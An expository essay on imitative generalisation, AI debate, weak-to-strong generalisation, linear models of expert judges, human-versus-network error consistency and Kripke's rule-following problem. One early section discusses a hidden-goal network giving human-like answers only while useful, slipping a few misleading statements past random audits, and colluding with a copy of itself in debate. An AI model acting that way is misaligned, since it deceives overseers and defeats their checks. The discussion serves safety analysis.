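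The error from treating statements as independent grows with the size of the text. A thousand rewordings of one statement with probability 0.9 should together lower log *Prior(Z)* by about 0.1 nats, but treating them as independent lowers it by 105. By comparison, the entire human preference for dogs over snow in the husky example amounted to 11.5 nats.

Sorting statements into separate groups won't solve this either. A network that generates sentences can usually move between two of them in small steps, so a chain of similar statements could lead from huskies to tomatoes. Each statement would depend heavily on its neighbours, and there would be no natural place to divide the chain into groups.

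Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought debate could handle this. One model might assign Z a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. If its opponent assigned 10⁻¹¹ to the second half instead, they would split that half again and continue until they disagreed about one sentence, which a person could judge. Irving objected that this seems to assume one can work out the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of small groups of statements.

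That assumption is false in general, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. For the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", any two are both true only when the roll is 1, which has probability 1/4, and all three are then true. For the statements "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3", any two are also both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could cite the correct probability for every pair as evidence that this impossible combination was fairly likely.

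Irving and Shah disagreed about how much damage such exceptions do. Shah expected that a sufficiently capable system would find and exploit them, so people would have to consider larger groups of statements as systems improved. Irving replied that an approximately true rule can still be safe if its error has a limit. In a well-designed computer calculation, for example, no input, however cleverly chosen, can push the rounding error past a known limit. This is a fair answer in principle, but nobody in the discussion had such a limit for judgements about text, and Irving said he wasn't sure the proposal worked.

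Irving did see a benefit in trying to score the whole of Z. He used an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to demand, and higher minimum wages only if it doesn't. A model could recommend stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another, and an ordinary debate about either would never compare the two. A method that estimated the probability of everything the model would assert would have to check for such conflicts. Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes with his own comments, suggested that debate could get part of this benefit by letting one side cite what the other would have said about a different question.

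### Whether an unsafe preference could survive

Christiano wanted a better prior because he feared what an ordinary network's prior might lead to, but his proposal relies heavily on ordinary networks to predict people's judgements, help search for Z and, in the larger versions, assist the judges. The commenter Chantiel asked how one could get a prior known to be safe by starting from one that might not be, and nobody in the thread replied. If an ordinary network could contain a system with its own goals, that system would have a reason to influence Z and to make the result look harmless to anyone inspecting it.

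The proposal partly addresses this problem, because people can test each imitating network on fresh random questions and detect one that often misreports their judgements. Christiano had conceded that these tests would miss failures too rare to appear in a sample. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also quotes Shah's opinion that the method gives a system an incentive to generalize as people do but doesn't ensure that it will, since it might give human-like answers only while that served some other aim.

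Z\* is harder to test than the networks, because rare flaws in it matter more. If it contained ten million statements and ten of them were there to mislead, somebody who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the ten, yet those ten could decide the answer to an important question. In a debate, an opposing model would have a reason to single out the misleading statements, so they would be much more likely to come to light than through random reading. That protection fails if the opponent has the same hidden aim, which is a real possibility when both debaters are copies of one network.

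## Why models can judge better than the people who labelled their data

A model trained only on one person's answers can be more accurate than that person. Psychologists noticed this decades ago, using models simple enough to show where the improvement comes from. People make mistakes, yet imitative generalisation treats their judgement as the standard for a model to match.

### Models of expert judges

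Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The fitting did not use the patients' actual diagnoses.

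He then compared the ratings and the formulas with the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas averaged 0.31. The improvement was small but consistent: 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they did better than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

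An equation from earlier research on judgement explains the result. If *r* is the correlation between a judge's ratings and the truth, then

*r = GRₑRₛ + C√(1 − Rₑ²)√(1 − Rₛ²)*

*Rₑ* measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and *Rₛ* measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* is the correlation between their errors, so it reflects any valid insight that doesn't fit a linear formula. The formula fitted to the judge has a correlation of *GRₑ* with the truth.

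For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *Rₑ* was 0.46, which gives the formula's 0.31. *Rₛ* was 0.77, so departures from the formula reduced the psychologist's own figure by about 0.07. Some of those departures reflected real insight, but this restored only about 0.05. (The formula need not resemble the psychologist's actual reasoning, as Paul Hoffman had pointed out in 1960.)

Later reviews found a similar advantage on average. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies with 1,110 models of individual judges. On average, the models' correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the judges' own, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. People beat their models on 11 of the 52 tasks listed, by the widest margins when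 estimating IQ from inkblot tests. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth also favoured the models but found that their success varied greatly between tasks.

### Formulas with random weights

Goldberg and others thought that a fitted formula worked by extracting the judge's underlying policy from inconsistent behaviour. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, raised the possibility that any reasonable linear formula would have done as well. He and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974 by choosing the size of each weight at random and keeping only its sign, so that a better exam score, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour.

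*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports that these random formulas on average matched or beat human judges in all five settings that Dawes and Corrigan examined. A formula can therefore have the same advantage over a judge as Goldberg's formulas without learning how the judge weighs the evidence.

Random weights work because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose there are seven measurements on the same scale, and each weight is a random number between 0 and 0.5. If the measurements are uncorrelated, a typical random formula has a correlation of about 0.88 with one that weights them all equally. If each pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the formulas is about 0.98, so they rank people almost identically.

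Yu and Kuncel ran a larger test on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven ratings using 10,000 sets of random positive weights and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Applying one random set to every candidate reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range produced by drawing new random weights for each candidate.

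People still deserve much of the credit for these results, because the psychologists supplied the seven ratings that the formulas combined. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to measure and knowing whether a higher value should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining the measurements. The formulas did better than the judges because their hypothesis class allows only weighted sums that use the same weights for every case. The random formulas did not use the overall ratings, which would be the labels if a model were trained on them.

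Labels matter when the learner has to work out the sign of each weight. Goldberg's formulas could give any scale a positive or a negative weight, and their correlations with the diagnoses ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, depending on which psychologist had supplied the labels. A formula from earlier research, which added three scales and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, but it had the advantage of being based on actual diagnoses.

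Changing the hypothesis class can also reverse the result while the labels stay the same. Dawes describes a 1976 study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time, linear models of them were right 72 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very uneven distributions, so he rescaled them, which changed the functions of the original ratios that a linear model could compute. He then fitted new models to the same officers' predictions, and 72 per cent of these models beat the officer they were fitted to.

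### Pooling random mistakes

More flexible learners can also reduce random error, by pooling the labels of similar cases. Suppose a labeller has to say whether each photograph shows a husky and gets 20 per cent wrong at random. A learner treats nine photographs as the same kind of case and gives them all the majority label. If they do all show the same breed, the learner is wrong only when the labeller has made at least five mistakes. The chance of four or fewer is

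*Σ (9 choose j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.98*

where the sum runs over *j* from 0 to 4. So the model is right about 98 per cent of the time, although its only source of labels is right 80 per cent of the time.

Averaging several people's answers to the same case also removes random error. The average judgment of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to this average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove, and it left out the non-linear insight that the psychologists shared.

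A learner that pools different cases also needs a way to group similar ones. Suppose it groups photographs by background and puts five huskies and four malamutes together because they are all standing on snow. It gives all nine the same label, so at most five (56 per cent) can be right. The same labeller's answers could therefore produce a model much better or much worse than the labeller, depending on the learner's inductive bias.

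Pooling can also reduce accuracy when the mistakes follow a pattern. If a labeller calls 60 per cent of malamutes huskies, each label for a malamute has a 40 per cent chance of being right, but the majority label for nine malamutes is right only about 27 per cent of the time. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965), that a model of several judges will reproduce any misconception they share.

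A learner may avoid copying a systematic mistake if no function in its hypothesis class can express that mistake. Suppose a teacher marks handwritten essays fairly, except for taking two points off every untidy one. A model is then trained on typed copies, which don't show the handwriting. If half the essays are untidy and untidiness is unrelated to anything in the text, the model can only learn the average deduction of one point. It will mark every essay one point too low but rank them correctly.

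The protection is weaker if the text contains a clue to the handwriting. If untidy writers also make more spelling mistakes, the model can reproduce part of the teacher's bias by taking off too many points for spelling. Removing a feature from the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn the bias that feature caused in the labels.

### Students that outperform a weaker labeller

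In 2023, Burns and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used GPT-2 in place of the person. They fine-tuned the much stronger GPT-4 on GPT-2's labels and tested it against the true answers. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) reports that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a variety of tasks, though it did worse than when it was trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues called the effect *weak-to-strong generalization*.

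Charikar and colleagues proved that such an improvement must occur under certain conditions. Let *t* be the true function, *w* the labeller's function and *s* the function that the student returns. The distance *d(f, g)* is the average of *(f(x) − g(x))²* over the inputs. The student's class must contain *t*, and it must be *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The student must return the function in its class that is closest to *w*. Then

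*d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)*

The student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the student's disagreement with the labels. If the labeller's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

To prove this, write *w − t* as the sum of *w − s* and *s − t*. Squaring the sum and averaging over the inputs gives

*d(w, t) = d(w, s) + d(s, t) + 2A*

where *A* is the average of *(w − s)(s − t)*. The inequality follows if *A* is not negative. Now move the student's function a small fraction *u* of the way towards the truth. Because the class is convex, the new function is still in it, and its distance from the labels is

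*d(w, s) + 2uA + u²d(s, t)*

If *A* were negative, this would be less than *d(w, s)* for a small enough *u*. But the student returned the function closest to the labels, so *A* can't be negative.

The essay example illustrates the inequality. Half the teacher's marks are two points too low, so their average squared error is 2. The student's marks are all one point too low, so their average squared error is 1. They also differ from each of the teacher's marks by one point, so the average squared disagreement is 1. The student's error therefore equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement (2 − 1 = 1). The disagreement measures the part of the teacher's error that the student couldn't express.

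The ideal hypothesis class therefore contains the truth but not the labeller's mistakes. If the student can match every label exactly, its disagreement with the labeller is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. This is a danger for a large network. Charikar and colleagues note that Burns's group got better results by adding terms to the training objective that made the student imitate its labeller less closely.

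Convexity holds when engineers fine-tune only a network's last linear layer, which is common practice. The network's representation of its inputs then comes entirely from pretraining. On this account, a strong student does well because its representation lets a simple function express the task but not the labeller's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that the student's improvement over the labeller almost exactly equalled its disagreement with the labeller.

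The larger model doesn't always have the advantage. When Charikar and colleagues greatly reduced the pretraining data, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one. The eight-layer network, trained on the two-layer network's labels, was then less accurate than the two-layer network, and the gap was larger when the two disagreed more.

The guarantee also held less closely on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of molecules, using labels from smaller models. In the best case on one dataset, the labeller's error minus the disagreement was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. On another dataset, the difference was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's error was 1.39. A second theorem allows for a student that can't express the truth exactly and is trained on a limited number of labels, but it adds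 terms to the bound that can be large. One shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

In classification, a student that disagrees with its labeller can be more or less accurate than the labeller. If the labeller gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong and the student disagrees on 4 per cent, the student's error rate could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if every disagreement corrects a mistake, to 14 per cent, if every disagreement changes a right answer.

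Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which scores predicted probabilities. For classes that are not convex, their student combines the predictions of *k* models, and the guarantee includes an extra error term that vanishes as *k* grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends Charikar's argument to a distance between predicted probabilities, but still assumes a convex class.

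### Errors that more labels cannot remove

The student's marks will stay one point too low however many essays the teacher marks. In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) argues that human supervision generally leaves an error floor like this, which larger models and more data cannot remove. His result is compatible with Charikar's because his theorem compares the student with the best function in its class, whereas Charikar's compares it with the labeller. In the essay example, the student's error of 1 is lower than the teacher's 2 but higher than the 0 it could have had.

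The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the learner gets information about the truth in training only through the human signal. Second, with enough data, the learner reaches the best possible fit to that signal. Third, every function that fits the signal best is worse than the best available function by at least some fixed amount, which is the floor. The proof is short because the third assumption almost states the conclusion.

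Whether the third assumption holds depends on the hypothesis class as well as the labels. Suppose someone knows the true average mark from an outside examination and restricts the student to functions with that average. Of these functions, the true one is closest to the teacher's marks, so the floor disappears without any change to the labels. But choosing this class requires knowing the true average, which no one can work out from the teacher's marks.

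Pretraining can also supply such knowledge. The strong students in the work by Burns's and Charikar's groups could use what they had learned before seeing the weak labels. If only the task labels count as the human signal, pretraining breaks the first assumption. Rodriguez Dominguez avoids this by counting human-written text as part of the signal. The floor then depends on all the human-written text the model learned from, so it gives little reason to think that a model can't do better than the people who labelled one particular task.

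Rodriguez Dominguez also considers cases that human labels don't distinguish, as when people call both huskies and malamutes "husky". He proves that every learner has a nonzero error under at least one possible truth that fits the labels. This is a worst-case result, like the no-free-lunch theorems, so a learner whose bias suits the actual truth could still do well.

Another of his theorems is too strong. According to it, optimizing for labellers' preferences must lead to a worse choice if those preferences are distorted by different amounts for different behaviours. But labellers who exaggerate how much better the best reply is will still choose it.

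The experiments give little support for a floor. Reward models trained on human preferences chose the preferred reply only 40 to 44 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Their accuracy also generally kept rising as the training set grew to 16,000 comparisons. On school mathematics problems, the human-only method chose the correct solution 69.6 per cent of the time. Adding another signal raised this to 100 per cent, but that was inevitable because the signal indicated which solution was correct.

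A medical study by Einhorn (1972), which Dawes describes, provides better evidence that labels can lack information. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, models fitted to those ratings did no better than the doctors. But the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a formula to the actual survival times.

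## When a trained model counts as a copy of human judgement

A model that corrects its labellers' mistakes is a less faithful copy of their judgement. This often doesn't matter, but a company may want to claim that its model decides as its own experts would. That claim can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the last.

### Four tests on one classifier

Suppose a labeller sorts photographs of sled dogs into huskies and malamutes, and engineers train a network on those labels. They then compare the labeller and the network on 1,000 new photographs from the same source, and look up the true breeds in kennel records.

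The weakest test is whether the network gives the same answers as the labeller on sampled cases. They agree on 960 of 1,000 photographs, which would satisfy many buyers.

A stricter test is whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labeller. The labeller goes by eye colour and calls 20 brown-eyed huskies malamutes. The network relies on coat texture and gets 20 other photographs wrong, all of wet dogs. The two disagree only on these 40 photographs and have no mistakes in common.

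An even stricter criterion is the *same response to changes*, which requires the network and the labeller to change their answers in response to the same edits. They fail it if changing a husky's blue eyes to brown makes only the labeller switch to "malamute", or if smoothing the coat slightly makes only the network switch.

Under the strictest test, *same process*, the network must reach its answers by the labeller's steps. This network fails because it uses different evidence, but a network could pass the other three tests and still fail this one.

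The random-sample guarantees behind Christiano's arrangement cover only whether the model gives the same answers as the human labellers. Perfect agreement would mean that it also makes the same mistakes, but at 96 per cent agreement all of its mistakes can still differ from theirs.

### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two sorters who are each right 98 per cent of the time will agree on about 96 per cent of photographs even if their mistakes are unrelated. The network's 96 per cent is therefore no evidence of a shared method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance. If the two accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂*, chance alone makes both right or both wrong on a fraction

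*c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

of the cases. If *o* is the fraction on which both really are right or both wrong, their *error consistency* is

*κ = (o − c) / (1 − c)*

It is 1 when the two make all their mistakes on the same cases and 0 when their mistakes are unrelated. For the sled dogs it is (0.96 − 0.9608)/0.0392, or about −0.02.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency on these pictures averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080 with people. The networks' mistakes were far more like each other's than like people's. ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with CORnet-S,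 a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets *κ* as a rate of copying. If one person or model copies another's result on some fraction of cases, is right or wrong independently on the rest, and is equally accurate overall, *κ* equals the fraction copied. By this measure, two people behave as if one copied a third of the other's results, while ResNet-50 behaves as if it copied about 7 per cent of a person's.

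However, unequal accuracy lowers the score. In the 2020 study, people averaged 75 per cent accuracy on silhouettes, and the networks averaged 54 per cent. At those accuracies, *κ* cannot exceed 0.56, even if the network fails on every picture that people fail on. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores in the 2020 study at least partly to such differences in accuracy.

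Later networks closed the accuracy gap with people but still made different mistakes. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets. More accurate models also made more human-like mistakes on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve.

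In their experiments, CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text from the web, came close to people on all measures. They used CLIP to relabel the 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the new labels. This ResNet-50 did no better on altered images than one trained on the original labels, so training on CLIP's labels did not give it CLIP's way of generalizing to such images.

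Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data with confidence intervals. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but each model's interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per participant or model, because an interval from 400 trials can span 0.2, about the size of the gap between people and models.

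More recent results support the same conclusion. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built for models trained on web-scale data, found scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) regrouped the 2021 images by how hard people found them. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most human-like across moderate and severe distortions. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, a newer design, under moderate distortion but less so under severe distortion. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, though the comparison didn't include the latest large commercial models.

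None of these studies compares a network with the people who labelled its training data. The laboratory participants did not label ImageNet, and most of the test images were unlike the training images. The results show how networks trained on human labels make errors on unfamiliar images, where the labels constrain their behaviour least.

### Small changes to the input

Adversarial examples are the best-known failure of the same-response test. Christiano expected a classifier trained by his method to remain vulnerable to them. A calculation shows why random sampling doesn't help much.

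A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a classifier's husky score is a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.0001 or −0.0001. If someone changes every value by one step at random, the score typically moves by about 0.04. If they raise the values with positive weights by one step and lower the others by one step, it moves by 15. A person would see no difference between the two altered pictures. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but for very small changes they behave enough like them that a similar method of choosing the changes works. Ordinary photographs almost never contain the harmful pattern of changes, so labelling more of them is an inefficient way to make a network less sensitive to it.

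Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks. The networks relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, but the training also made their response to other image changes less human. The stronger the adversarial training, the worse they performed on randomly distorted images, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent.

How the changes are chosen can also bias the comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. The small reduction that made a picture unrecognisable lowered people's success rate by 71 percentage points on average and the machines' by only 14. Ullman and colleagues had picked the pictures by finding where people failed, which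 may be why the machines seemed to lack a human sensitivity to detail. When a later study picked them by finding where a network failed, the network had the large drop and people had the small one.

Adversarial examples have a similar bias, because attackers calculate them from the network's weights and nobody can do the same with a brain. They show that the network classifies those pictures differently from its labellers, but people may have comparable blind spots.

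### Matching every answer by a different process

In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called a formula fitted to a judge's decisions a "paramorphic" representation, meaning that it can reproduce the decisions without describing how the judge makes them. He borrowed the term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

Suppose a second labeller checks a dog's eyes first and says "husky" if they are blue. If they are brown, the labeller checks the dog's size and says "husky" only if it is small. A formula gives one point for blue eyes and one for small size, and outputs "husky" if the total is at least one. The labeller and the formula agree on all four combinations of eyes and size, so they make the same mistakes, and changing either feature affects both answers in the same way.

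Yet the labeller never checks the size of a blue-eyed dog, while the formula always needs it. Response times might reveal this difference, since the labeller should answer faster when the eyes are blue. If a photograph shows only a blue-eyed dog's face, the labeller can still answer, but the formula has no size to add. Two processes that give the same answers on every familiar input can therefore behave differently on a new kind of input. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann accordingly treat shared mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

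### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, an ambitious attempt to copy human judgement. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 participants made. The training loss counted only the participants' responses.

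On the tenth of participants held back for testing, Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64 per cent (geometric mean). Specialized psychological models gave them about 57 per cent, and Llama without the fine-tuning gave them 56 per cent. Llama nearly equalled the specialized models before it was trained on any of these choices, so much of Centaur's success probably comes from its pretraining.

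Binz and colleagues also tested more than whether Centaur gives the same answers as people. In the "two-step task", participants pick a spaceship that usually flies to one planet and sometimes to another, where they may find treasure. Some people repeat whichever choice was last rewarded. Others also consider whether the flight was usual or unusual, which is the better strategy. When Centaur played the game on its own, its simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, much like real players. The researchers then replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, a story absent from the training data. Centaur gave people's choices a probability of 60 per cent, against 54 for a specialized model and 53 for Llama.

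Critics doubt that such results reveal anything about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that nobody had tested Centaur severely. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) argues that agreement with data is poor evidence for a claim if the method was unlikely to expose flaws in the claim. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These tests are fair because Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

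*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and that the same method would fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the mixture of strategies in the two-step task, but points out that the model has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice.

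The original paper offers a partial answer. Binz and colleagues regard letting Centaur play on its own as a much stronger test than predicting the next choice, because early errors can accumulate. They also used a study in which people predicted the moves of either another person or an artificial player with matched statistics, and found the artificial player harder to predict. Centaur was also less accurate on the artificial player, at 35 per cent against 64 per cent for human moves. This is good evidence that Centaur has learned a specifically human weakness. It doesn't answer *Not Even Wrong*, because someone could presumably fine-tune Llama on an artificial player's choices and get a good model of that player.

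Whether Centaur needs a human-like process depends on how scientists use it. Musslick (2025) discusses it as a simulated participant that could help scientists plan experiments. Realistic behaviour is enough for judging which of two designs is more promising. Scientists also need evidence about the process if they want to explain why people choose as they do, or if they intend to rely on Centaur in an experiment very different from the 160.

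### When there is no single judgement to copy

All four tests assume that the labeller has a definite answer to copy, but people's answers to the same question vary. Suppose a labeller who sees a difficult photograph many times says "husky" 80 per cent of the time and "malamute" the rest. Two of the labeller's own answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always says "husky" will match the labeller 80 per cent of the time. The model matches more often because it leaves out the labeller's inconsistency, which is also how a model can become more accurate than its labeller. A faithful copy would say "malamute" a fifth of the time and would match less often.

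When labellers disagree, the training objective that the engineers choose determines what the model copies. If half the labellers give an essay 2 out of 10 and half give it 8, a model that minimises squared error will give it 5, a mark that none of them gave. A model that minimises absolute error can give any mark from 2 to 8, because they all have the same average error. A model that predicts a probability for each mark can represent both groups, but the engineers must still decide which mark a student receives.

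Majority votes can also produce a set of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose three labellers agree that a chatbot's reply is acceptable only if it is both accurate and polite. Ana finds one reply accurate and polite, Ben finds it accurate but rude, and Cleo finds it polite but inaccurate. Most of them call it accurate and most call it polite, yet most call it unacceptable. A model trained on the majority answer to each question would label the reply accurate, polite and unacceptable. Each labeller's answers are consistent, but combining them by majority vote makes them inconsistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

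People may also change their minds after thinking longer. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues limited their participants to a fifth of a second per picture to make the comparison with simple networks fair, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The same labeller could give a first impression, a considered answer, or an answer reached after reading background material, as in Christiano's fuller proposal. A model trained on first impressions may copy them very well and still predict the labeller's considered view poorly.

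### Kripke's problem about rules

Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* raises a deeper difficulty. Kripke presents an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein held it. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit both functions, but under quus the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

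Goodman's riddle about green and grue concerns what the evidence gives us reason to expect, while Kripke's sceptic doubts that there was ever a fact about which rule a person meant. If the sceptic is right, a labeller's past answers don't determine what the labeller should say next, any more than they determine what a model will say. Instructions don't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret their words too.

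The natural reply is that this person was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, and engineers can find that out by asking. Psychology partly supports this reply. Griffiths's *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases* describes how experiments can reveal people's inductive biases. Researchers can therefore study how someone will extend a category to new cases.

Kripke raised three objections to the reply. Dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit, the dispositional account implies that they are correctly following some other rule rather than adding wrongly. Finally, a disposition determines what a person will answer, but a rule is supposed to determine what the person should answer.

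The reply still works well for much of machine learning. Engineers who want to know what a labeller would say about a sampled photograph can specify the wording, the time allowed and the information supplied, and then ask. Christiano's arrangement does this, and his clarified claim requires only this. A labeller could also judge photographs of dogs well within a lifetime. But the same-mistakes test requires a standard for what counts as a mistake, and a labeller's dispositions can't provide one. Kennel records provided that standard for the sled dogs, but no such records exist for a question such as whether a joke is offensive.

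One could count an answer as a mistake if the labeller would withdraw it on reflection. This is often sensible, but reflection can also lead people from a right answer to a wrong one, so someone has to decide which kind of reflection counts. In Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, we say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers generally agree with ours, and we correct them when they don't. For labels, the standard then depends on which community the engineers consult.

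Kripke also considered whether a machine could embody the rule and settle the matter. He answered that machines break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. Likewise, we can't learn what a trained network's labellers meant from its answers to new cases, because we would already need to know what they meant to tell a correct answer from a malfunction.

### Who is responsible for a learned error

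In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), the researcher Sara Hooker argues that developers share responsibility for a model's harmful mistakes, because their design choices, as well as the data, affect which people it fails. One of her examples is compression, which shrinks a network by removing weights or storing them less precisely. Compression often leaves average accuracy almost unchanged but does disproportionate damage on rare kinds of input. If 5 per cent of dogs are wet and compression raises the error rate on them from 10 to 30 per cent, that alone raises the overall rate by only one percentage point. Compression doesn't change the labels, so the labellers can't be responsible for the increase.

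Hooker accepts that data matter, but argues that collecting perfectly balanced data is often infeasible because nobody can list and label every group that might be affected. She concludes that developers should also look for designs that do less harm with the data they have.

There is a good case that training data matters more than architecture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that training data seemed to influence a network's pattern of mistakes more than anything else. Networks with very different architectures made similar mistakes after training on the same images. The researchers also report evidence that mistakes were less similar when one architecture was trained on two very different image sets. If every available architecture fails on the same images, switching architectures is unlikely to help.

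The choice of labels can be decisive. For example, in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower priority. A better learner would only have predicted the costs more accurately. Training the model on more direct measures of illness greatly reduced the gap. The cost records were presumably accurate, so the error lay in the developers' decision to use costs as labels.

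"The data" can therefore mean the answers people gave, the inputs they saw or the question someone chose to ask, and labellers normally control only the answers. To find the source of an error, engineers can first show the case to the labellers again. If the labellers give the same wrong answer, as with a brown-eyed husky, the model has copied them correctly, and the labellers need better instructions or more expertise. If they give the right answer, as with a wet dog, the engineers can train several other learners on the same labels. If only one learner makes the error, its design is probably the cause. If all of them make it, the training set probably lacks the photographs needed to prevent it.

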